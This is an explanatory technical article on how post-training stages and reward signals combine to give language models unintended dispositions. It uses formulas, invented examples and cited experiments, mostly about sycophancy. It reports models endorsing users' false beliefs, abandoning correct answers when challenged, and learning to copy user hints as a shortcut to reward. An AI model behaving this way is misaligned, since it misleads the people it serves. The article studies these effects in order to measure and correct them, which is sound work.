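# How Harmless-Looking Post-Training Stages Combine to Give AI Models Unintended Dispositions

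## What post-training consists of and what counts as an interaction

Post-training is all the training that comes after a language model has learned to predict text from a large corpus. The resulting base model can continue any document but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Post-training turns it into an assistant and takes less time than the first phase. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of open models built mainly at the Allen Institute for AI. It reports that the 32-billion-parameter version took about 47 days of training for the base model and about 9 for post-training.

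A training recipe specifies the stages of a post-training run, their order, the data, the reward signals and the optimiser settings. A component is any part of the recipe that someone can change or approve on its own. A disposition is the finished model's tendency to behave in a certain way across many contexts. Sycophancy, for example, is the disposition to endorse or flatter a user's view even when it is wrong. Teams often test components separately and then combine them. OpenAI did this for an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, noticeably more sycophantic. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) tentatively traces the change to several adjustments that had each looked beneficial alone.

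### The usual stages

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) normally comes first. It trains the model on prompts paired with example responses. Each update raises the probability that the model gives to each successive token (a word or part of a word) of the example, so the model learns to imitate. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an open recipe from Amazon with 9.01 million such examples, some of which came from other language models. SFT alone produced a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) that scored higher on four of five benchmarks than the vendor's own finished assistant, which was built on the same base model.

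The data mixture and the learning rate matter in this stage and every later one. The data mixture is the share of each kind of data in the whole, which can differ greatly depending on whether one counts examples or tokens. In Rufus-Air's SFT data, mathematics makes up 12.7% of the examples but 29.4% of the tokens the model trains on, because worked solutions are long. A reviewer who checks only the share of examples would therefore underestimate how much of the training signal comes from mathematics. The learning rate scales how far each update moves the model's weights. Chang and colleagues used a peak rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ for SFT, after finding 3 × 10⁻⁴ unstable, and 10⁻⁶, a fiftieth of that peak, for reinforcement learning on reasoning and code.

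Preference optimisation follows in many recipes. The input is a prompt with two responses, one "chosen" and one "rejected". In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model, a separate network that turns a response into a single number, so that chosen responses score above rejected ones. The language model then writes responses of its own, known as rollouts, and each update makes the high-scoring rollouts more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the separate network. As *Value Drifts* (2025) sets out, DPO expresses the reward through the model itself:

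r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives response y to prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability under a fixed reference copy. Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when comparing two responses to the same prompt. The constant β converts a departure from the reference into an amount of reward. Training widens the gap in implicit reward between the chosen response and the rejected one, so the model comes to lean towards whatever distinguishes the chosen response.

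Preference data can label responses "chosen" and "rejected" without a human comparing them. For part of Olmo 3's preference data, Ettinger and colleagues took the chosen response from a large model, Qwen3 32B, and the rejected one from a small relative, Qwen3 0.6B. Larger models also write longer answers, so the preference signal reflected length as well as quality, and the team had to cap the length difference at 100 tokens in the chat and multi-turn data to restore concise answers. Length is easy to notice and filter, but other consistent differences between the two sets of responses may be hard to notice and filter.

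Reinforcement learning stages often include a penalty on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference copy. The penalty discourages large movements, and its weight varies a good deal in practice. The 32-billion-parameter model in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) had a KL weight of 0.1 in its final stage, while Chang and colleagues set the weight to zero for their reasoning stage. The KL weight, the learning rate and the number of updates together govern optimisation strength, meaning how far training pushes the model from its starting point towards high reward.

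*OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) as replacing the learned reward model with a fixed rule. The model makes several attempts at each of a set of problems whose answers a program can check, and the program gives 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one. In GRPO, a widely used RLVR algorithm, the signal for each attempt is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Every token in an attempt gets the same value, including tokens that didn't affect the result. A group in which all attempts succeed or all fail gives no signal, so Chang and colleagues kept only problems on which the model's average reward was above 0 and no higher than 0.8. Their reasoning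 stage raised the score on GPQA, a set of expert-written science questions, from 68.2% to 73.5%.

On-policy distillation also trains the model on its own rollouts, but a teacher model supplies the signal. At every token the student writes, training moves the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's. *Understanding the Synergy Between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (Acikgoz, Li and colleagues, 2026) classifies the methods by how detailed the guidance is and whose text it applies to. SFT gives detailed guidance on someone else's text. RLVR and distillation both use the model's own text, but RLVR gives one bit of guidance per attempt, while distillation gives detailed guidance. Developers use distillation to combine separately trained skills in one model. *Turing LLM Post-Training* (2026) lists four specialist runs, for code, instruction following, mathematics and agent tasks,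 followed by a 400-step distillation stage that consolidates them. *MOPD* (2026) applies the same idea to a 309-billion-parameter model, which matched or exceeded the corresponding teacher on most benchmarks.

Real recipes repeat and rearrange these stages. Rufus-Air runs eight in a row, with RLHF last. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes frontier post-training as a loop. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, for example, went through SFT, reinforcement learning, SFT again on its own best outputs, and reinforcement learning again. In all of these recipes, later stages change the same weights that earlier stages set. Chang and colleagues say that, for this reason, their ordering does not protect earlier gains.

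The names of the post-training stages are a poor guide to the disposition that results. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, took 1,000 multiple-choice questions that a model answered correctly, challenged its answers with prompts such as "Are you sure?", and counted how often it switched to a wrong answer. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model switched in 12.5% of cases after SFT, 31.6% after DPO and 33.0% after RLVR. In Tülu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model with the same three stages in the same order but different preference data, the rate fell from 11.4% after SFT to 7.0% after DPO and 5.3% after RLVR.

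### Measuring an interaction

Take two components, A and B, and let f be the measured rate of some behaviour. The interaction effect is

I = f(A and B) − f(A) − f(B) + f(neither)

Walter and Belo (2023), in *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials*, use this formula for patients who receive both, one or neither of two treatments. *Identification of an additive interaction using parameter regularization and model selection* calls it the interaction contrast, its name in epidemiology. The contrast equals [f(A and B) − f(B)] − [f(A) − f(neither)], the effect of adding A when B is present minus the effect of adding A when B is absent. If A has the same effect in both settings, I is zero.

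Suppose a model is sycophantic in 10% of test conversations with neither change A nor change B, 12% with only A, 13% with only B, and 31% with both. A alone adds 2 percentage points and B alone adds 3, so if their effects simply added, the rate with both would be 15%. The interaction is the remaining 16 points.

The formula needs four trained models, and recipe reports seldom include all four. They usually compare each stage with the checkpoint it started from, as Rufus-Air does, which gives f(A and B) − f(A). In the invented example, a developer who applied A first and B second would attribute 19 of the 21 extra points to B, although B alone adds 3. If B had come first, the same method would have attributed most of the points to A. (When A and B are stages, swapping them can also change the final model itself, but that is a separate quantity called an order effect.) Chang and colleagues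 made one more informative comparison by starting the same instruction-following stage from two different checkpoints. The stage gained more when it started from the checkpoint after reasoning training than when it started from the SFT checkpoint.

Interactions are also harder to detect than single effects, because the estimate combines the errors of four measurements. With 1,000 independent test conversations per model, the 16 points in the example have a 95% margin of error of about 4.5 points either way, not counting variation between training runs that differ only in random seed. Walter and Belo note that even clinical trials with this design often have too few patients to detect an interaction.

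The size of I, and even its sign, depends on the scale of f. In another invented example, four models have rates of 10% with neither change, 30% with A alone, 30% with B alone and 62% with both. In percentage points, each change adds 20, which predicts 50% with both, so the interaction is positive, at 12 points. In log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), each change adds 1.35. Adding 1.35 twice to the starting value gives 62%, so there is no interaction. In ratios, each change triples the rate, which predicts 90% with both, so the interaction is negative.

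Whether two factors count as interacting can depend on the scale. According to *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, if two factors both cause an outcome, the effect of one will always vary with the other on at least one of the two usual scales, sums or ratios. "These components interact" is therefore nearly uninformative until someone names the scale. In the first example, the components still interact when the scale changes. Without an interaction, the log-odds and ratio scales both predict a rate near 15.5%, but the observed rate is 31%.

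Percentage points are useful for deciding whether to release a model because they track how many conversations go wrong, while log-odds are closer to the mechanics of training. Rearranging the DPO formula above shows that the log-odds between two responses equal the reference model's log-odds plus the difference in reward divided by β. If two rewards add and β is fixed, they therefore shift the log-odds by the sum of their separate shifts. On a single prompt, two independent effects would produce rates like 10%, 30%, 30% and 62%. This argument weakens when f averages over many prompts with different starting points. *Measuring additive interaction using odds ratios* warns epidemiologists against inferring a causal mechanism from a statistical interaction, and the same caution applies here on any scale.

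Olmo 3's preference data come close to a real example. They are mainly 125,000 pairs from the large-versus-small method and 125,000 pairs ranked by a GPT model acting as judge. Blank and colleagues trained on each part alone. The rate of sycophantic switching was 12.5% with neither part, 21.1% with the GPT-judged pairs, 38.1% with the large-versus-small pairs and 31.6% with the full set. Adding the two separate increases to the baseline would give 46.7%, so the interaction is about −15 points. It is also negative in log-odds. The full-set rate is closer to 29.6%, the average of the rates for the two parts, as if one dataset had diluted the other. But the design is not a clean two-by-two, because the full set is twice as large as either part and includes another 10,000 multi-turn pairs.

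Ettinger and colleagues made a similar comparison of capability on a development checkpoint. The average benchmark score rose from 51.9 to 57.4 with GPT-judged pairs, to 57.6 with large-versus-small pairs, and to 60.4 with both. They call the two signals complementary, and the combination does beat either alone, but the interaction is −2.7 points because the separate gains overlap. On BIG-Bench Hard, a reasoning benchmark included in the average, the interaction is +11.5. These figures don't come from repeated training runs, so they are weak evidence about any one benchmark, but they do show that an interaction depends on the measurement as well as the pair of components.

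The measurement can also hide an effect completely. When Blank and colleagues had the user name a specific wrong answer, Olmo 3 switched 97.5% of the time before DPO and 96.7% after. DPO more than doubled sycophancy under vaguer challenges, but no increase showed up here because the rate had almost no room to rise.

### Three explanations for a bad combination

When approved components produce a model that nobody would approve, the components may have interacted, but there are two other possible explanations. People tend to call all three interactions. The invented rates below show how they differ, assuming that 20% is the highest rate a reviewer would accept.

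| Invented case | Neither | A only | B only | Both | I (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True interaction | 10% | 12% | 13% | 31% | 16 |
| Harmless contributions that add up past the limit | 10% | 16% | 16% | 22% | 0 |
| One flawed component that review missed | 10% | 10% | 31% | 31% | 0 |

Two components, A and B, truly interact when one changes the other's effect. Their combined effect then can't be worked out from measurements of A alone and B alone, however accurate, and a reviewer who adds the two will get the wrong result.

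When the components' contributions add up, measuring each one separately provides enough information, but the rule for using those measurements is at fault. Each component is within the 20% limit, and no one adds up the contributions. A limit on the total for the whole recipe would have caught the problem without any additional training runs.

A flawed component that passes review is an ordinary failure of testing. B was bad from the start, but nobody measured sycophancy, or they used a test like the named-wrong-answer challenge, on which every version of the model scores close to 100%. Calling this an interaction would shift attention from the inadequate testing to the combination of components.

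An ablation, which repeats the training run with one component removed, helps distinguish these cases. When only one component is flawed, removing it restores the 10% rate, and removing the other changes nothing. When the contributions add up, removing either component lowers the rate by 6 points, and the two together account for the whole 12-point rise. In the true interaction, removing A lowers the rate by 18 points and removing B lowers it by 19, which adds up to 37 points even though the rate rose by only 21. If a team ablates only one of these components, that component will seem to be the main cause.

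Actual recipes have more than two components and can fail in several of these ways at once. The following sections group cases by these three explanations, but a case's classification is provisional if nobody trained models on each component alone.

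## How optimising a reward strengthens sycophancy that nobody asked for

A reward signal scores whole responses, so training on it strengthens whatever the high-scoring responses have in common. If responses that agree with the user tend to score higher, the model will learn to agree more often, even if nobody meant to reward agreement. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the size of this change under an idealised version of RLHF and identifies the feature of the preference data that causes it.

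### The change as a covariance

Their starting point is the standard RLHF objective. The model gains by earning reward and loses by moving away from π_base, the model that entered the stage:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − (1/β) KL(π ‖ π_base)

Here, a larger β means stronger optimisation, because it weakens the KL penalty, which is equivalent to multiplying the reward. The β in the DPO formula above has the opposite effect, since a larger value holds the model closer to its reference.

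Suppose that training could set the probability of every response to a prompt freely. The best solution is then

π_β(y|x) = π_base(y|x) · e^(βr(x, y)) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the average of e^(βr) under the starting model and makes the probabilities add up to 1. In other words, training reweights the responses that the starting model already gives. At β = 1, a response that scores one point more than another becomes 2.72 times as likely relative to it as before. A response that had no chance of appearing at the start still has none.

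Now let g(x, y) measure some behaviour. For sycophancy, g is 1 if the response endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. After training, the average of g is the starting model's average of g · e^(βr), divided by Z(x). Subtracting the starting average of g gives

E_β[g] − E_base[g] = (E_base[g · e^(βr)] − E_base[g] · E_base[e^(βr)]) / Z(x) = Cov_base(g, e^(βr)) / Z(x)

The covariance is positive when the behaviour and the exponentiated reward tend to be high in the same responses. Z(x) is always positive, so the sign of the covariance determines whether the behaviour becomes more or less common. This holds even if the reward isn't defined in terms of the behaviour.

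For a yes-or-no behaviour the formula becomes easier to read. Let p be the starting model's probability of agreeing, m₁ the average of e^(βr) among its agreeing responses, and m₀ the average among its correcting ones:

change in agreement = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z(x)

In an invented example, the starting model agrees with the user's mistake on a prompt 20% of the time, and the reward model gives every agreeing response 1 and every correcting response 0. At β = 1, m₁ is 2.72, m₀ is 1 and Z is 1.34, so agreement rises by about 20 points, to 40%. At β = 2 it reaches 65%. The factor p(1 − p) is small when the model almost always agrees or almost always corrects, so the rate then changes by fewer points. If the model had agreed only 1% of the time, the same reward at β = 1 would have raised the rate to 2.7%.

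*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) argues that when sycophancy is measured by how often a model changes its answer, the result depends on both how far the user's claim moves the model and how firmly the model held its answer beforehand. According to the paper, post-training changes the firmness far more than the effect of the user's claim. Blank and colleagues measured answer changes in Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, so some of the differences they found between stages may come from changes in how firmly the models held their answers.

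When optimisation is weak, e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr, and the formula simplifies further:

change in agreement ≈ β · p(1 − p) · (mean reward of agreeing responses − mean reward of correcting responses)

In the example with p = 20%, β = 0.1 gives a rise of 1.6 points, almost exactly the true figure. So for a small amount of training, comparing two averages is enough to predict the direction. Stronger optimisation puts more weight on rare responses with very high rewards, which can reverse the effect.

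Shapira and colleagues prove a similar result for best-of-N sampling, which involves no training. It draws N responses from the starting model and returns the one with the highest reward. The behaviour changes by N times its covariance with U^(N−1), where U is the share of the model's responses that score no higher than the given one. If every agreeing response outscored every correcting one, a model that agrees 20% of the time would agree 36% of the time at N = 2 and 83% at N = 8.

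### From rater bias to a reward gap

In RLHF the reward comes from comparisons. The usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is that the difference in reward between two responses equals the log-odds that a rater prefers the first. If raters prefer the first 60% of the time, the odds are 1.5 to 1 and the reward difference is log 1.5, or about 0.41.

Agreement and correction are compared directly only in mixed pairs, where one response endorses the user's mistake and the other corrects it. The gap in mean reward between agreeing and correcting responses comes from these pairs. Shapira and colleagues define rater bias as the average log-odds, over mixed pairs, that raters prefer the agreeing response. They prove that the reward gap exactly equals this bias if the reward model has unlimited data and the raters' preferences fit the Bradley–Terry assumption.

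A slight bias can have a large effect. If raters prefer the agreeing response 60% of the time in every mixed pair, training multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5 to the power of β.

| Agreement before training | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 7.1% | 36.8% |
| 20% | 27.3% | 65.5% | 93.5% |

In their final stage, the OLMo 2 developers used a KL weight of 0.1, which corresponds to β = 10. The comparison is loose because rewards come on different scales and real training usually stops short of the optimum.

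The same table shows that the stages interact. Suppose a fine-tuning stage raises agreement from 1% to 20%, and a preference stage with β = 5 then raises it to 65.5%. Without the fine-tuning, the preference stage would raise agreement only from 1% to 7.1%, so the interaction is about 39 percentage points. In log-odds the interaction is zero, because the preference stage multiplies the odds of agreement by 7.6 in either case. A team that tested the preference data on a model that rarely agreed would see a rise of six points and might reasonably accept it, even though the same data would add 45 points to the fine-tuned model.

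Raters can prefer agreement in most comparisons even when the learned reward doesn't favour it on average. Suppose that 90% of the agreeing responses win 60% of their comparisons against corrections, while the other 10% are so bad that they win one time in a thousand. Raters then choose the agreeing response 54% of the time, but its average log-odds of winning are −0.33, so the learned reward penalises agreement on average. Counting wins is therefore not a safe way to check a preference dataset for this bias.

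Real preferences may not fit the Bradley–Terry assumption, in which case the bias and the reward gap can have opposite signs. Shapira and colleagues show that a bias above 0.22, roughly a 56% preference for agreement, still guarantees a positive gap if all the true and predicted preference probabilities on mixed pairs lie between 10% and 90% and the reward model's predictions are off by 2 percentage points on average.

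Some raters may prefer a response that endorses a mistake because they find it more supportive, even if they don't share the user's belief. Shapira and colleagues cite Sharma and colleagues, who found that responses matching the user's beliefs were more likely to be preferred after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. Other raters may share the user's misconception. That would matter most when the person who writes a prompt also judges the responses, so Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that giving the two jobs to different people would make the reward less sycophantic.

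Sycophancy is a bias towards whatever the user believes, so balancing a dataset between two sides of a debate does not remove it. Raters who favour left-leaning answers for left-leaning users and right-leaning answers for right-leaning users show no overall political tilt, but a reward model can still learn from their ratings to score agreement highly.

Shapira and colleagues see their analysis as a reason to replace human raters with feedback from written rules or other models. Results from Olmo 3 suggest that this won't be enough. Blank and colleagues found that each of the two main parts of its preference data increased sycophantic switching, although no human had compared the responses in either. Any method of choosing between responses can strengthen sycophancy if the preferred responses tend to be more deferential than the rejected ones.

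### Reward gaps in public reward models

To find out how often such gaps occur, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions from TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and similar sets and added pressure from the user, who either suggested an answer ("I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure") or challenged the model's first reply ("I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"). For each prompt they generated 128 responses, instructing the model to support the user in half of them and to put accuracy first in the other half. Three public reward models trained on human comparisons, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, then scored the responses.

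Agreeing responses had the higher mean reward on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, but the reward favoured correction on most prompts. The share favouring agreement was slightly larger for the "Are you sure?" challenges. It was similar across the three reward models, so the larger ones were no better at favouring correction. Whether a whole training run makes the model more sycophantic depends on how many prompts favour each kind of response, how large the reward differences are, and how often the model switches between agreeing and correcting.

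They then tested whether the gap predicts how optimisation changes sycophancy. They split the prompts by the sign of the gap and ran best-of-N sampling with a separate model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 that had been through SFT. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. The theorem nearly guarantees this result when the gap is measured on the same model's responses, but here a gap measured on one model's responses predicted the direction of change in another's. A version of the same Llama model trained with PPO, a common RLHF algorithm, was also more sycophantic than the SFT version, although this compares only one pair of models.

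Shapira and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the 30 to 40% figure. The agreeing and correcting responses came from different instructions, so they probably differed in tone as well as content, and the experiment did not control for length or sentiment. A reward model that scores confident, encouraging prose highly would therefore seem to favour agreement. Whether the reward comes from tone or agreement may not matter much for predicting a training run, because a model that agrees in an encouraging tone gets the reward either way, but it does matter for someone trying to repair the preference data.

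### A penalty on agreement

If the reward favours agreement, the obvious repair is to subtract something from it. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest sufficient correction. On prompts where the user holds a false belief, they replace r with r − λA, where A is 1 for an agreeing response and 0 otherwise, and set

λ = max{0, (1/β) log(m₁ / m₀)}

The resulting model agrees with false beliefs no more often than the starting model did. Of all models that meet this condition, it is the closest in KL divergence to the one ordinary RLHF would have produced. In the example where 60% of raters prefer agreement, the penalty λ is 0.41, which exactly cancels the bias. When the reward already favours correction, λ is zero and training proceeds as usual. Finding a separate λ for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so the paper also describes a version with a single penalty that keeps the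 average rate of agreement with false beliefs from rising.

They have not trained a model with this penalty, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling by subtracting a similar agreement signal. The method needs a reliable detector of agreement and a way to tell which of the user's beliefs are false. Agreement can be subtle, as when a response never endorses a claim but includes only the facts that favour it. If the detector misses such cases, training will push the model towards them.

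The correction also depends on earlier training stages. It returns agreement to its level at the start of the current stage, so if an earlier stage left the model agreeing with 20% of false claims, the penalty preserves that 20%. m₁ and m₀ are averages over the starting model's responses, so a λ calibrated for one checkpoint may be too small or too large after the SFT data changes.

### Sycophancy from a reward for correct answers

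Agreement with users can also rise when a program checks the reward and no rater is involved. Shapira and colleagues treat a tilt towards agreement in such a reward as a fault in the checker. When the user is wrong, a sound checker scores agreement 0 and the right answer 1, so their formula predicts that agreement will fall. But Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, found a case in which agreement rose almost as far as it could.

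They describe training with an equation that George Price published in 1970 to track traits in evolving populations. In their version the population consists of the model's responses. Let s be a response's score for some trait, T the average score, and ω the probability of a response after an update divided by its probability before. The average of ω is always 1. The change in T over one update is then

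ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω · Δs]

The covariance, called the selection term, is positive when the update makes responses with the trait more likely. For example, if 20% of responses agree with the user, and an update multiplies their probabilities by 1.2 and all others by 0.95, the covariance is 0.04 and agreement rises to 24%. The formula from Shapira and colleagues is the special case in which ω equals e^(βr)/Z, the ratio that ideal RLHF would produce.

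The other term, transmission, covers changes in the score of a given response. For sycophancy it is zero, because the same sentence is equally flattering whichever checkpoint wrote it. It can matter for traits inside the network. Soubki and colleagues tracked one feature, a recurring pattern of internal activity, while training a 2-billion-parameter model on arithmetic word problems. Over the first three updates, selection raised the feature's average level by about 0.10, because responses that activated it became more common. But the same text came to activate it less, which lowered the level by about 0.15. The measured level therefore fell by about 0.05, and we could not tell from that figure alone that selection had favoured the feature.

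To study sycophancy, Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small assistant model, on multiple-choice arithmetic such as (36 + 22) × 6 with four options. Each prompt included a hint from the user, for example "My guess is B." The hint was correct 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the condition, and a control condition had no hints. The reward was 1 for the correct option and 0 otherwise, whether or not the answer matched the hint. Each run had 100 updates, with 16 new questions per update and eight responses per question. They repeated every condition with three random seeds and used the same underlying questions across conditions.

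They tested all the models on 512 other questions, each with two different wrong hints. They measured how often a model picks a wrong option when the hint suggests it, minus how often it picks the same option when the hint suggests a different wrong one. A model that ignores hints scores 0, even if it guesses at random or always answers B, and a model that copies every hint scores 1.

Models trained with hints that were correct at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint. For models trained with hints that were correct 10% or 25% of the time, or with no hints, changing the hint had almost no effect at the end of training. In every condition, the sum of the selection terms over the run was within 0.033 of the measured change.

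The dividing line makes sense because there are four options, so a hint that is right 25% of the time is no better than a random guess. An answer that matches such a hint is no more likely to be correct than any other. At 50%, copying the hint earns twice as much reward as guessing. The model could write at most 16 tokens per answer, which left little room to work out the sum, so copying was probably the easiest way to improve.

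The model was never rewarded for following wrong hints, but it uses the same weights for every prompt, so what it learned from prompts with correct hints carried over to prompts with wrong ones. The formula from Shapira and colleagues leaves out this effect because it treats the responses to each prompt as optimised separately. The Price equation includes it because ω measures how the update actually changed responses to the test prompts.

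The model learns to follow hints only when training combines a reward for correct answers with hints that are right at least half the time. In the no-hint control, which had only the reward, the model did not learn to follow hints. Hints alone cannot change the model, because they are only text in the prompt and this kind of training makes no update without a reward. When the other three cases (reward only, hints only and neither) are about equal, converting to log-odds or ratios cannot remove the interaction, unlike the one between fine-tuning and preference training above.

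Neither the prompts nor the reward would look suspicious to a reviewer. The checker makes no mistakes, and users do offer guesses that are right more often than chance. Hints are also harmless when they are accurate only a quarter of the time. The problem is the correlation between the hint and the correct answer, which depends on both the prompts and the reward.

The experiment is weaker evidence of how common the effect is in practice. It used one small model on an artificial task, and a model that could do the arithmetic would gain little from copying a hint that is right half the time. The same pressure could appear on problems at the edge of a stronger model's ability, where a user's guess is better than the model's own. Developers often select problems of this difficulty for RLVR.

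Soubki and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty for the unwanted trait from the reward, much like the agreement penalty, but they did not test it either. In this task the penalty would have to apply only to answers that match a wrong hint, because penalising every match would also punish correct answers.

### Warmth training without a reward

A single stage of imitation can also raise sycophancy, without any preference data or reward. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT, with 3,667 model responses. They instructed GPT-4o to rewrite each response in a warmer style without changing its meaning or factual accuracy. They then fine-tuned five assistant models, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o, on the rewritten responses.

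Ibrahim and colleagues tested the models on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions. The warm versions gave wrong answers more often than the originals, by 7.4 percentage points on average. The difference was 11 points when the user stated an incorrect belief and 12.1 points when the user also expressed an emotion.

Only about 4 of those 11 points are sycophancy, because the warm models made about 7 points more errors than the originals even when the user expressed no belief. Those 7 points are a general loss of accuracy on these questions. A team that checked only standard capability benchmarks and refusals would have found little wrong. The warm models scored about as well as the originals on broad knowledge and mathematics, with one exception in the smallest model, and refused harmful requests at similar rates.

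The controls point to warmth as the likely cause of the extra errors. When Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style, these models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above the originals' to 13 below. The warm models also wrote shorter answers, but their error rates were still 7.0 points higher after adjusting for length. A system prompt asking models to be warm, without any fine-tuning, had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect.

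This kind of side effect can occur without a reward, because the Price equation applies to any update that changes the probabilities of responses. Fine-tuning on warm text makes warm responses more likely. Ibrahim and colleagues hypothesise that warmth often comes with validation and a reluctance to contradict in the human writing that models learn from. If the same is true of the model's own warm responses, imitating warm text will strengthen these tendencies along with warmth.

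The warmth data is therefore closer to a flawed component that review missed than to an interaction. It raised sycophancy on its own in five models, and a test in which users state wrong beliefs would have revealed the problem before the data was combined with anything else. In the hint experiment, no test of the reward without the hints could have revealed the problem. This classification is provisional because all five models had already been through post-training. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that earlier preference training may have taught models to value harmony over honesty, and that fine-tuning can amplify this pattern. Repeating the experiment on models without that earlier training would help show whether the warmth data raises sycophancy by itself.

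### Why the formulas do not forecast a training run

A developer can estimate the covariance in the RLHF formula before training by sampling responses from the starting model and scoring them. The estimate predicts the result an ideal optimiser would reach if it treated every prompt separately. Real training stops earlier and generalises between prompts, and in the hint experiment generalisation was enough to produce the opposite of the predicted result.

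The Price equation makes no such idealisation, but computing ω requires the model both before and after the update. Soubki and colleagues therefore call the equation a form of accounting, which attributes a change that has already happened, and do not claim that it forecasts training. Predicting the next hundred updates would also require a rule for how the covariance changes as the model changes, which they leave to future work.

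Comparing checkpoints that are far apart doesn't solve the problem. In one set of runs, Soubki and colleagues compared the starting model with the model three updates later. A few responses had become so much more likely than the rest that 512 samples carried about as much information as 6 to 12 ordinary ones. The estimates became more reliable later in training, when each update changed the model less.

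The same difficulty applies between stages, because each stage starts from the checkpoint the previous one produced, and the covariance depends on that checkpoint's responses. A reviewer who has the reward model and the prompts but not the checkpoint cannot calculate the covariance. If someone replaces the SFT data, an estimate from the old checkpoint may no longer apply, even if the preference stage stays the same.

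A trait's correlation with the reward before training gives some guidance about how training will change it. In the runs on arithmetic word problems, Soubki and colleagues chose ten internal features that correlated with correct answers before training, five positively and five negatively, and five more with almost no correlation. The positively correlated features generally became more active, and the negatively correlated ones less active. But in the runs that trained only the later layers, these changes levelled off after three to five updates, while the model's accuracy on the training problems kept improving. Extending the early trend over all 20 updates would have predicted the right direction but greatly overestimated the size of the changes.

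## Combining reward signals

Most post-training runs use several reward signals, such as correctness, helpfulness, safety, format or length. Each update needs a single number per response, so the developer has to choose a rule for combining the signals. That rule can change which behaviour training strengthens, even when every signal looks sensible.

### From several rewards to one number

The simplest rule is a weighted sum:

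R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_K r_K

*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) combines seven rewards for writing code in this way. Passing every test has a weight of 0.60, resembling a reference solution 0.30, running without errors 0.25 and running fast 0.20. Correct format, valid syntax and successful compilation each have a weight of 0.05.

Developers can instead set a constraint, such as a minimum safety score, and adjust a penalty during training until the model meets it. Shapira and colleagues describe an example, a single penalty on agreement. Developers can also use a gate, which counts one reward only if the response has already earned another.

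### Small additions that reverse a preference

Suppose the primary reward scores a sycophantic answer 1.0 below a candid one. A developer then adds three signals that each score the sycophantic answer 0.4 above the candid one. The table shows the combined difference and how often a model that starts out sycophantic 20% of the time would be sycophantic after ideal RLHF with β = 5.

| New signals added | Sycophantic score minus candid score | Sycophancy after training |
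|---|---|---|
| None | −1.0 | 0.2% |
| Any one | −0.6 | 1.2% |
| Any two | −0.2 | 8.4% |
| All three | +0.2 | 40.5% |

Training still makes the model less sycophantic than it was at the start when one or two of the reward signals are added, but it doubles the rate of sycophancy when all three are. A team that tested each signal alone and every pair would therefore find nothing alarming.

Each signal adds 0.4 to the difference and 2 to the log-odds, whatever other signals are present, so the rewards don't interact on either scale. They interact strongly in percentage points, because each signal alone adds about one point and all three together add 40. Adding up the three differences and comparing the total with 1.0 would have revealed the problem.

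Signals that are unaffected by sycophancy can also weaken the primary reward if the weights have to sum to 1. With four equal weights and three such signals, the reward difference shrinks from −1.0 to −0.25, and the sycophancy rate after training rises from 0.2% to 6.7%. This dilution can't reverse the preference by itself, but a signal that rewards agreement can then reverse it more easily.

Real reward signals can slightly favour agreement. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three datasets of human preferences. In one, HH-RLHF, the preferred response was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. Much of the preference for agreement in these datasets came from cases where the user was right. They also trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model using a language model as judge, with grading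 instructions that stressed values such as empathy and supportiveness. After 1,000 steps, it agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than models trained with instructions that played those values down. They had chosen values that seemed likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values moved the rate in both directions.

### Why stated weights differ from effective weights

GRPO subtracts the mean reward of a group of rollouts from each response's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that this division discards information when the reward is a sum of several rewards. Suppose there are two rewards, each 0 or 1, and two rollouts per prompt. On one prompt the rollouts' totals are 0 and 1, and on another they are 0 and 2. The means are 0.5 and 1, and the sample standard deviations are 0.71 and 1.41, so both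 prompts give the same advantages, −0.71 and +0.71. Training therefore reinforces a response that earned both rewards no more strongly than one that earned only one.

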